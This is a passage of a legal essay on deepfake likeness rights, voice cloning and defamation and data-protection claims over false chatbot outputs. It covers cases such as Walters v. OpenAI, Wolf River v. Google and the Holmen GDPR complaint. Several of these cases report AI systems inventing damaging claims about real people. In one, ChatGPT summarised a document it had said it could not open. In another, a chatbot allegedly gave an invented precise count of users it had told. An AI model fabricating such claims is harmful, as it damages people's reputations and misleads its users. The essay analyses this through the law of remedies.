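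Justitia, a Danish think tank, worries that this limit makes the position of satire unclear, because Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation". A member of parliament raised this concern with the minister in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29* and asked whether the government had documented any deepfake that threatened Danish democracy.

According to the ministry's notes, satire is safer the clearer it is, and politicians have to tolerate more than private people do. In a video, both the pictures and the sound should make the satire obvious, because people often watch with the sound off. These tests are sensible but don't help Stampe much with her own video. It would probably stay up if it was mainly satirical and viewers could easily tell, but she would have a better case if the only clue was a word at the end.

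Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and says the courts will draw it. In most cases, however, a platform will decide first, and it has as little reason to keep a doubtful sketch up as it does under the American 48-hour rule. The person who posted the sketch can at least appeal under the Digital Services Act, but that doesn't help much if the joke was about an election and the appeal succeeds only after the election is over.

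The draft also lets news organisations show an imitation when reporting on current events requires it. Without that exception, a broadcaster would need the imitated person's consent to show viewers which video was fake.

### A face that someone else can buy

Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright professor, argued in August 2025 that Denmark had the right idea but the wrong legal framework. A member of parliament then asked the minister to explain the apparent paradox of using copyright, which is built largely for licensing and payment, to stop people from sharing something (Folketinget, 2025).

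The practical worry is that a young actor who needs the work has little bargaining power and may sign whatever contract the studio offers, including a clause that lets it use his digital double permanently. The studio would have had less to ask for before the law treated his likeness as something he could trade.

The Danish draft partly addresses this. Consent must be voluntary, specific and informed, and a person can withdraw it at any time for future publications. A collecting society can't license ordinary people's faces in bulk, as it can songs. But the draft also lets people sign a contract transferring the right to use an imitation of them, and withdrawing consent doesn't cancel that contract. An actor who withdrew consent could keep his imitation out of the studio's next film but still owe the studio money.

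This objection shouldn't decide the matter, in my view of the balance

The risk comes from the terms on which people can sell rights in their face and voice, and a legislature can limit those terms while keeping the right to object to a copy.

### Tennessee and the NO FAKES Act

Tennessee goes much further in treating a likeness as ordinary property. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended an older statute to cover voices, including simulated ones. A person's rights in their name, photograph, voice and likeness are "freely assignable and licensable" and pass to heirs. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf, which is useful to a singer with an active label but a concern for one who has fallen out with it.

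Under the Act, someone who publishes a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can be liable. So can a company that distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular, identifiable person's likeness without permission. A website that offers only a clone of one country singer would fit that description, but a general-purpose model that can imitate the same singer probably wouldn't, however good the imitation is.

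The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Under the version introduced in April 2025, people could license their digital replicas but could not sell the right itself while alive. A licence would have to be in writing and could last at most ten years, which would solve at least part of the young actor's problem. After death, the right could last for up to 70 years if the heirs kept using it.

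A person who found an unauthorised replica would send the platform a notice. The platform would have to remove the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible, and larger services would also have to use digital fingerprints to block matching uploads. The bill has no fixed deadline like the Take It Down Act's 48 hours, but unlike that Act it would let the harmed person sue. She could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the platform to identify the uploader. This would spare her a "John Doe" lawsuit, but digital-rights groups object that people could use it to unmask anonymous critics without a judge first reviewing the request.

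The bill would make companies liable for products or services primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. It would also count as intellectual property law under Section 230, so platforms could not use Section 230 as a defence. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that a platform could face damages of up to $750,000 per work, and that platforms would have to monitor for AI-generated likenesses as well as remove them on request.

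Such large sums would strengthen platforms' incentive to remove too much. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody, and it protects platforms that follow the removal procedure. That protection makes matters worse for a satirist, because a platform gets it by removing the video, but has to trust its own judgement that an exception applies if it leaves the video up. The Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled a vote on the bill for 18 June 2026, and there are no reports that Congress has passed it.

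### Two voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, have tested what older law can do without such a statute. Strangers hired them through Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace, to record scripts, paying Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. According to their complaint, the clients told Lehrman the recordings were for academic research and told Sage they were test scripts for radio advertisements.

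The clients were in fact working for Lovo, a company that sells AI-generated voices. In 2023 the couple heard a podcast host interview a chatbot whose voice sounded like Lehrman's. They allege that Lovo had cloned both their voices and was selling the clones under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

They sued in federal court in New York in 2024, and Judge Paul Oetken ruled in July 2025 on which claims could continue. He dismissed their federal trademark claims because the clones did not mislead customers about who stood behind Lovo's product. He also dismissed most of the copyright claims. US copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, so a new recording that imitates them does not infringe it, even if nobody can hear the difference. A claim over Lovo's use of Sage's actual recordings survived.

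The more promising claims came from state law. Since 1903, New York has banned the commercial use of a person's name or picture without written consent. The legislature passed the ban after the state's highest court ruled against a young woman whose portrait had appeared in flour advertisements, and later extended it to voices. Judge Oetken held that the statute could apply to an AI clone, and he also let the actors pursue claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices. He did not decide whether Lovo had broken any of these laws.

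Lehrman and Sage are in a better position than most people whose voices are copied. They had a contract, formed through messages with the clients about what the recordings were for. Lovo was also selling the clones, which matters because New York's statute applies only to advertising and trade. The retired teacher has no contract with anyone, and the man who made her praise the bypass wasn't selling anything.

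Not all of the newer laws would have been easier for the two actors to use against Lovo. Lovo's service offers many voices, so the company could deny that the service's primary purpose was to copy any particular person without permission. Under the NO FAKES Act, Lovo could also argue that a product called "Kyle Snow" does not specifically identify Paul Lehrman. Neither argument would matter under the Danish draft if Lovo had published a sample of the clone on its website, because the only questions would be whether listeners could mistake the sample for Lehrman and whether he had agreed.

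## Walters v. OpenAI: a false accusation shown to someone else

When a chatbot writes something false about someone, the older law of defamation covers the injury. A right in one's face and voice doesn't help, because a paragraph of text doesn't imitate anybody. In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that a false statement of fact about them, which would damage their reputation, was communicated to at least one other person. They also have to prove fault and harm. Lawyers call the communication "publication", even if it was one remark to one listener.

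### How ChatGPT accused Mark Walters

In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a court complaint and asked for a summary. The case involved the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT warned Riehl that it could not open the link and had no information about the relevant period, according to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank. It still produced a summary, in which the foundation's founder was suing Mark Walters for embezzling its money.

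Walters hosts two syndicated radio programmes and is a spokesman for the foundation. He had not used ChatGPT, and the real case had nothing to do with him. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up.

Walters's lawsuit against OpenAI in Georgia appears to be the first over a chatbot's defamatory output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason gave OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if no disputed fact could change the result.

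### Why he lost

The summary was false, and ChatGPT had shown it to someone other than Walters. But Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of "actual facts" without checking. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. The lawsuit was also more recent than ChatGPT's training data. And OpenAI pointed out in a court filing that a line under the text box at the time warned that "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The judge added that the output conveyed no defamatory meaning because Riehl had not believed it.

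Walters also failed to prove fault. A private person usually has to show negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Judge Cason treated Walters as a public figure because each 15-minute segment of his programme reaches 1.2 million people, but held that he would have lost under either standard.

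Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however hard it tried to prevent them. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, but another claimant might be able to. In Walters's case, ChatGPT warned that it could not open a document and then summarised it anyway. An expert could testify that a careful developer would have made ChatGPT stop after the warning.

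On actual malice, OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce such errors as industry-leading, and Walters called no witness to contradict him. Law professor Eric Goldman observes on his blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that OpenAI is so dominant that it essentially sets the industry standard and will therefore probably always meet that standard.

Finally, Walters admitted in his deposition that the summary had done him no actual damage. American law sometimes presumes that a serious accusation causes harm, but Walters could not rely on that presumption after his admission. He also could not get punitive damages, because he had not first asked OpenAI for a retraction.

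Goldman calls the lawsuit terrible and thinks other courts can learn little from it. The result seems right, since the only known reader quickly found out the accusation was false and the accused man lost nothing. The ruling came from a Georgia trial judge and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but her reasoning about warnings could do a lot of harm to other claimants if those courts adopt it.

### The weight of a disclaimer

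Practically every chatbot comes with a warning that it can make mistakes. Goldman points out that if such a warning is enough to prevent liability, there is no point in bringing these cases. The person accused in the output never agreed to the warning and usually never sees it.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer to this. Defamation law depends on how readers understand the words, and a warning can change that even if the person described never agreed to it. Nobody reads a novel as a report of real crimes, for example. But people don't use novels to look up a contractor or a job applicant. A reader who learns that a chatbot "may" be wrong will still assume that most of its answers are right, or they would have little reason to ask.

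A general warning should therefore rarely decide a case. The warnings to Riehl were much more specific because they concerned the document he had asked about, and they justify the result better than the line under the text box does.

The judge's point about Riehl's disbelief may not apply elsewhere. In Delaware, a claimant has to show only that the reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the reader believed it. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a case about Google's AI, Judge Adams (2026) relied on that difference when she declined to follow *Walters*. She also refused to consider Google's disclaimers before she had evidence of their wording and of which users saw them.

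### Wolf River Electric's lost customers

Unlike in Walters's case, readers apparently believed and acted on the output about Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company that installs solar panels. In September 2024 its employees searched for the company on Google and found an AI Overview, an AI-written summary that Google displays above the ordinary results. The summary stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceiving customers about savings and hidden fees, although he had never sued the company.

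The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) describes the four sources that Google cited for the claim that the attorney general had sued Wolf River. An announcement by the attorney general and a local news report about it concerned other solar companies and did not mention Wolf River. The other two sources, a customer review and a newspaper article about hidden fees in the solar business, did not refer to any such lawsuit.

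Google's search box made matters worse by suggesting "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. Google says its suggestions reflect real searches. The false summary may therefore have kept spreading, as worried customers searched for the lawsuit and their searches led Google to suggest it to others. One version of the summary advised readers to contact the attorney general, and Wolf River alleges that several customers did.

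Google included a disclaimer: "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." But readers saw it only if they clicked "Show more". Someone choosing an installer isn't looking for legal advice, so even a reader who found the disclaimer might not have connected it with the accusation.

Wolf River's lawyers list about $390,000 in sales that it lost in nine days of March 2025. One customer cancelled a $39,680 contract and mentioned lawsuits he had found on Google. Another turned down a $26,400 proposal. A third cancelled a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive had assured the customer that the summary was false. A non-profit organisation then withdrew from two projects worth about $174,000.

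The company claims far more than that, putting its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter and estimating its total damages in June 2025 at $110 million to $210 million. The sales in the complaint amount to less than 2% of the 2024 figure and come from a different year. They are also prices rather than profits. Google can argue that some customers left because of genuine complaints. Wolf River's lawyers say the newspaper article did not mention a lawsuit against the company. They say two of the other sources did not mention the company at all, but they do not say this about the article.

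Even so, Wolf River has a much better case than Walters had. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, gives two reasons: the company does not seem to be a public figure, and it appears to have evidence of real losses. If a court agrees that Wolf River is a private figure, the company may have to prove only that Google was negligent.

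No court has yet decided whether Google is liable. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but on 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had acted too late. It had 30 days to move the case after receiving the letter claiming $24.7 million, and it took almost three months. No later ruling had been reported by early December.

Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, also alleges a specific loss. He is suing Google because an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender, and he says he lost a concert as a result, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary no longer appears.

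### When the provider knows and the output comes back

Before it sued, Wolf River tried and failed to correct the summaries with Google's own tools, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). A failed complaint like this can still help in court. In *Walters*, OpenAI knew only that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, whereas a provider that has received a proper notice knows that a particular claim about a particular person is false. If the model repeats the claim, a jury could find the provider careless or even reckless.

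Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, relies on this argument. He sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google over 22 statements, including false claims that he had raped a minor and shot a man in the leg.

Starbuck had first complained publicly to Google in December 2023, when its chatbot, then called Bard, tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee wrote to him the same day. Ten weeks later she told him that she had tried and failed to help, and that she had resigned. Google's legal department received two further letters from him, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after the second letter.

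Google asked the court to dismiss the case without relying on Section 230, and it assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory. Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026. She held that the letters might help to prove actual malice, because Google might have known of the false statements and done nothing while its AI repeated them. At this stage of a Delaware case, Starbuck needed only to show that he could conceivably win.

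The standard will be much harder to meet at trial. Starbuck will have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people at Google responsible for the output knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It isn't obvious who those people are when each answer comes from a machine that a large team maintains. Judge Adams did not rule out that they include the lawyers who received Starbuck's letters.

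What Starbuck told Google will matter too. The judge had not seen the letters, and the 22 statements accuse Starbuck of very different things. A company that has learned he did not storm the Capitol doesn't necessarily know that he never shot anyone. Google can argue that its model writes each answer anew, so nobody could have deleted the next false sentence in advance. That argument is fair for new accusations but weak when the model repeats an accusation that a letter had already quoted word for word.

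Providers can also block output about a person. In 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a filter is crude, since it also blocks true statements and affects other people named Brian Hood. But its existence makes it hard for a provider to claim that it could do nothing.

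James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois may provide a clearer test. Keene is a former FBI operative whose story Apple dramatised in the series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that an AI Overview in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The details resemble those of Larry Hall, the prisoner whose confidence Keene had to win for the FBI, so Google's AI may have confused the two men. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead. In October Keene amended his complaint to allege that the false statements had continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them. One of the new examples again describes him as serving life without parole. By mid-October Google had not responded to the amended complaint.

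### Who else saw it?

A claimant must prove that somebody else received the false statement. Asking a chatbot about oneself doesn't meet this requirement, because a statement that only its subject has read doesn't harm their reputation. Courts generally presume that somebody read a newspaper article, but a chatbot may write an accusation once, in a private conversation, and word it differently or leave it out when the next person asks. Walters could identify Riehl, but most people accused by a chatbot will never hear about it from the user.

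Starbuck's evidence on this point is thin. He alleges that two people approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them, but his complaint does not name them. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that they would probably need to be found and questioned. His largest figure comes from the AI, which allegedly told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe the same AI he accuses of constantly lying about him.

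Judge Adams accepted the figure for now because she had to assume in his favour that it might be true. But a chatbot does not normally have access to a count of what it has told other users, and it can invent a precise number just as it can invent a criminal record. The figure should carry very little weight at trial unless Google's records support it.

Those records are the only good evidence of who saw what, and the provider holds them. National Law Review reports that in January 2026, in copyright cases against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, including ones that did not reproduce the claimants' works. Someone suing for defamation could ask for a search of the records for their name, but usually only after the case has survived a motion to dismiss, and the provider may have deleted the conversations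 by then. Anonymised logs would show that somebody had received the accusation, but not whether that person was the claimant's employer or a stranger.

Wolf River avoided this problem because its customers told it why they were leaving, and one sent a screenshot. A job applicant rejected because a recruiter asked a chatbot about her will probably get no explanation.

### Two German court orders

A claimant in Germany can get an injunction against a false statement without proving fault or financial loss. On 6 August 2025 Grok publicly replied to an X user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that denies receiving any public money. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, Campact could act because everyone on X could see the exchange.

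The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for Campact on 23 September, less than seven weeks after the post and without a hearing. In LG Hamburg (2025), the judges put the burden of supporting the claim on xAI because the claim was damaging to Campact in context. xAI could respond but submitted nothing on the point. The court therefore treated the claim as untrue and issued a provisional order forbidding xAI to repeat it. Each violation can cost the company up to €250,000.

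The judges held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account, so it made no difference that an AI had written the post. They also rejected the idea that users don't take a chatbot's statements as facts. They noted that Grok described its answers as fact-based, so users would if anything give them particular weight. Judge Cason concluded nearly the opposite about ChatGPT, although Riehl had received specific warnings that Grok's readers on X had not.

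A Munich court took a similar view of Google's AI Overviews on 28 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to fraudulent schemes. Google did not correct them even after the publishers sent it a formal demand to stop, ASIS International reports. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the answers. The court replied that the sources cited in the summaries did not support the accusations, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. Wolf River makes the same complaint about the four sources in its case. Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling.

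The German orders are fast but narrow. Campact received no compensation, and any fine would go to the state. The orders also don't correct the false statement for people who have already read it. A newspaper can print a correction for roughly the same readers, but a correction in a chatbot's later answers would probably reach someone else. A provider that keeps its logs could send a correction to every account that received the accusation, but no court appears to have ordered this. European data-protection law adds a right to have false personal data corrected, and using that right doesn't depend on finding anyone who read the data.

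## The Holmen complaint: data-protection rights against a false output

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he was the father in a notorious murder case. It said that two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had died in a pond near the family home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder their brother. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to the real one.

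Holmen was the only known reader of the false output, so a defamation claim in the United States would probably have failed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects him as the data subject, whoever typed the question. If a neighbour had typed it, though, Holmen might never have learned of the output.

### What the complaint asks for

On 20 March 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Datatilsynet, Norway's data-protection authority. Norway is outside the European Union but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area.

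The complaint from noyb (2025) alleges a single breach, of Article 5(1)(d). That provision requires personal data to be accurate, and requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb wants Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune its model (train it further on selected examples) until it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asks Datatilsynet to limit OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation. It suggests a fine, which could be up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but doesn't ask for compensation.

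The request for fine-tuning matters more than the request to delete the output. The output is stored in a saved conversation, and deleting it would not change how ChatGPT answers the next person who asks.

Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT's output may not accurately reflect real people, and noyb treats this as an admission that the company cannot comply with the accuracy rule. This goes too far because the law requires reasonable steps, not perfection. But a warning doesn't make the output more accurate, and a taskforce of European data-protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are not enough to satisfy the rule, since people are likely to take ChatGPT's output about individuals as fact. OpenAI's disclaimer should therefore help it much less here than it did against Mark Walters in Georgia.

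### The rights, article by article

Suppose a recruiter in Lyon asks a chatbot about a nurse, and it falsely replies that she lost her licence for stealing morphine. The recruiter mentions the claim to the nurse, who has never used the chatbot.

Under Article 15, she can ask the provider whether it is processing data about her. If it is, she can get a copy of the data and learn where it came from and who received it. The provider normally has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex, and usually can't charge her.

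The list of recipients could be the most valuable part. In *RW v Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that people can generally demand the recipients' actual identities, not just categories such as "business customers". If chatbot users count as recipients, the provider might have to search its logs for everyone who received the morphine story. It would object that this exposes what its users ask about, and Article 15 does protect other people's rights. No court appears to have decided the point. The provider could at least tell her how many accounts had received the accusation, and when.

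In practice, people have struggled to get much simpler answers. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy researcher, wrote to OpenAI on 27 March 2023 after ChatGPT credited him with articles he had not written. The correspondence lasted ten weeks. *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data* (Olejnik, 2023) says that OpenAI described in general terms how its models worked and where their data came from, but never gave him a full answer about his own data. He also wanted to know who was receiving texts about him, and his *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity* points out that this included everyone who asked ChatGPT about him.

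Article 16 gives the nurse a right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. Article 17 lets her have data erased on certain grounds, for example if the provider processed it unlawfully, with exceptions for things like freedom of expression. Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This may help the nurse more than money would, because the correction would reach the recruiter. noyb appears to have wanted something similar for Holmen, since it used a heading in its complaint to ask that OpenAI notify everyone who received the output.

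If the provider refuses, Article 77 lets her complain to the authority where she lives or works, or where the breach took place. If the authority tells her nothing for three months, Article 78 lets her sue it, but a short progress update may be enough to prevent that.

She can also sue the provider directly in France under Article 79, without waiting for the authority. This costs more but can be much faster. Offlimits used the GDPR to win its order against Grok in 35 days, although that order also relied on Dutch procedure. The EU Court held in September 2025 that the GDPR does not itself give people a right to an injunction against future breaches, but national law may provide one.

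Article 82 provides compensation for financial and non-financial damage. The court held in *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone is not enough, but the damage does not have to be serious. If the nurse can show that she lost the job because of the answer, she can claim lost wages.

Holmen would find it harder to get compensation. He told noyb that his greatest fear is that someone could read the story and believe it. The EU Court has accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. But in a case where an electronics shop handed a customer's papers to the wrong person, who returned them without reading them, it held that a purely hypothetical risk does not count. Holmen may therefore have to show that someone else read the story.

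### No record to edit

Training gives a language model billions of numbers that determine which words are likely to follow which. The model generates each answer from these numbers when someone asks, not from files about people. A chatbot can therefore produce a false claim about someone even though nobody has stored that claim anywhere, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains.

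The murder story may well have been an invention of this kind, though nobody outside OpenAI knows. noyb cites the correct details as evidence that ChatGPT was using Holmen's real data. Those details could also be partly luck, because Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a model that invents a Norwegian family has a fair chance of placing it there. Whether they were luck hardly matters to the accuracy claim, since the answer gave his full name.

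noyb had already asked OpenAI for a simpler correction. In April 2024 it complained about a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). Olejnik had received much the same answer a year earlier, when OpenAI offered to stop ChatGPT from generating his name at all.

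Blocking a name, as OpenAI did with Brian Hood's, is quick and fairly reliable, but it also blocks true statements about the person. That might be fine for Holmen, who never wanted a chatbot to discuss him. But Olejnik works as a researcher and consultant, so a chatbot that cannot mention him puts him at a disadvantage. He called the offer to block his name an "obvious misunderstanding" of what he had asked for.

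A narrower filter on the output could let ChatGPT discuss Holmen but stop any answer that describes him as a murderer. Whoever writes the filter has to anticipate the different ways of wording the accusation, in Norwegian as well as English. The filter might also stop an accurate summary of the noyb complaint, which puts his name next to the word "murder" many times.

noyb argues that only retraining the whole model without the disputed data, which is extremely expensive, would let Holmen be sure the story had gone. Even retraining doesn't seem to guarantee that. If the model made the murders up, there was no false article to remove from its training data, and a new model trained on data that never mentioned him could still generate a false past for him. Fine-tuning costs far less and could train the model to respond that it has no information about him. But a differently worded question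 might still bring the story back, and OpenAI would have to repeat the work for each new model. Olejnik asked whether anyone was developing "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. Researchers have since proposed many methods, but they have often managed to recover material that the methods were supposed to remove.

ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer because OpenAI changed it to search the web when users ask about people. But the underlying model may be no more accurate than before, and the fix works only if the chatbot runs a search and uses the results correctly. Google's AI Overview searched the web for Wolf River Electric but cited pages that didn't support its accusation against the company.

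noyb's reply is that hiding false data from users is not enough, because the GDPR also covers data that a company processes internally. This depends on whether the model itself contains personal data, and the authorities have not agreed on that. Hamburg's took the view in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model.

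An authority could help Holmen without settling the argument. It could order OpenAI to keep the accusation from reappearing, to test this with differently worded questions whenever it releases a new model, and to report the results. OpenAI could choose the method. Olejnik would need a further remedy, because having the model say nothing about him would not correct the error.

### Where the cases stand

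Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company deals mainly with the data-protection authority of the country where it has its main European establishment, even if a complaint comes from elsewhere. OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023 and made its Irish company the provider of ChatGPT to European users in February 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* describes the change as an apparent effort to reduce friction with regulators.

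noyb tried to keep the Holmen case in Norway. It complained only about OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office made no real decisions about the model. A LinkedIn search had found just 22 employees there, most of them in sales and customer support. The argument seems to have failed, because an entry from June 2025 in noyb's case log names Ireland's Data Protection Commission as the lead authority.

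Olejnik filed in Poland on 29 August 2023, before the Dublin office opened, and his case has not moved faster. On 20 September 2023, the Polish authority announced that it was handling the complaint (Olejnik, 2023, *OpenAI GDPR Complaint supplement*). In May 2025, its president told a reporter that a decision would come within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

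The authorities opened their Grok investigations themselves. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X's Irish company over intimate and sexualised images that Grok had apparently made and published on the platform. Two weeks earlier, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office had opened investigations into both X and xAI (ICO, 2026). The inclusion of xAI could matter to someone like South Carolina Roe, whose father allegedly used Grok without sharing the pictures on X, because the Irish inquiry, as announced, concerns Grok within the X platform.

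| Case | Began | Latest known position | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olejnik's complaint (Poland) | 29 August 2023 | No reported decision by early December 2026 | More than three years and three months |
| noyb's birth-date complaint (Austria, then Ireland) | 29 April 2024 | Pending in December 2025 | At least 19 months |
| Holmen complaint (Norway, then Ireland) | 20 March 2025 | Pending on 24 November 2026 | 20 months |
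| British investigations into X and xAI | 3 February 2026 | No reported decision by early December 2026 | Ten months |
| Irish inquiry into X over Grok | 17 February 2026 | No reported decision by early December 2026 | More than nine months |

The birth-date complaint shows some of the reasons for delay. Austria's authority first tried to get the two sides to settle. OpenAI answered the access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit in Dublin in January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed it, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

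Data-protection authorities also have many complaints to handle. Poland's authority received 12,827 in 2025, up from 8,056 in 2024, and issued 2,020 decisions in individual complaint cases, according to UODO's *Report on the activities of the President* (2026). In Norway, nearly half of the complaints that reached Datatilsynet in December 2025 were wholly or partly AI-written. Mehammer (2026), in *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet*, observes that AI makes complaints easier to write but not necessarily easier to handle. Someone with a false output to report can now draft a complaint in minutes, but it joins a queue of complaints from other people who can do the same.

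Still, data-protection authorities can move quickly. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and lifted the block about a month later, after OpenAI had made changes that included a way for people to have inaccurate information about them erased. OpenAI told the Italian authority, too, that correcting such information was technically impossible.

Mirosław Wróblewski, who heads the Polish data-protection authority, banned Meta from showing fraudulent advertisements that used the likenesses of the businessman Rafał Brzoska and the television presenter Omenaa Mensah. In *Dwa lata walki o świadomość ochrony danych*, an interview with Witowski (2026), he says Meta challenged him in court and gave up after four defeats. Meta's lead authority is Ireland's, but the GDPR lets other authorities take urgent measures in their own countries for up to three months. Datatilsynet could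 in theory have taken such measures for Holmen, but it would have struggled to show urgency because ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story before noyb filed the complaint.

Sometimes a regulator's request is enough to stop a practice. In November 2026 the Irish commission asked X to stop training AI models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a report by POLITICO. The suspension protects people who have never used Grok Bot and could hardly have known that it was collecting information about them.

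### Russmedia: checking before publication

In August 2018 somebody used Publi24, a Romanian classified-ads site, to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, a higher court reversed the award, and a third asked the EU Court of Justice how to apply the GDPR.

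On 2 December 2025, more than seven years after the advertisement appeared, the court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in it, jointly with whoever had posted it. Russmedia's terms allowed it to copy, distribute and modify advertisements for its own commercial purposes, so it was not merely storing them for other people. The data concerned the woman's sex life and therefore fell within the "special categories" that Article 9 protects most strictly, even though the information was false.

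A marketplace in this position must identify advertisements with such sensitive data before publishing them. It must check whether the advertiser is the person described and, if not, refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. Russmedia could not avoid these duties under the EU rule that shields hosts from liability for material they don't know about, so taking the advertisement down within an hour was not necessarily enough. The Romanian court still has to decide what she gets.

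The *Russmedia* judgment did not involve AI, but an advertisement illustrated with an intimate deepfake would raise nearly the same issue. The judgment matters to harmed people because it requires the site to act before the picture appears, and a failure to do so can lead to compensation under Article 82. The American 48-hour rule and the Digital Services Act's notice system both depend on a report, which someone who hasn't discovered the picture can't make.

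The ruling's effect on social networks is less clear. Their terms usually claim broad rights over what people post, so a court could well treat them as controllers too. But the special categories also include health, religion and political opinions. If X had to verify consent before anyone could post that a friend was ill or had joined a political party, it would have to delay a huge number of harmless posts and probably abolish anonymous accounts. Courts will have a strong reason to confine the duty to marketplaces, or to content where a check is practical. It would be sensible to include sexual images of identifiable people, because software can already detect most of them before publication.

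The ruling would help Holmen less if someone posted ChatGPT's story about him, because criminal convictions fall under Article 10 rather than the special categories. The court did not decide whether a platform must look for information about convictions in advance.

### The user at home, and people in the United States

The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. A man who makes a deepfake of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer can probably rely on this exemption, in which case his colleague has no data-protection rights against him. He loses it if he posts the picture for anyone to see. The tool's provider cannot rely on the exemption, because the GDPR still covers companies that supply the means for private activities, as its preamble makes clear.

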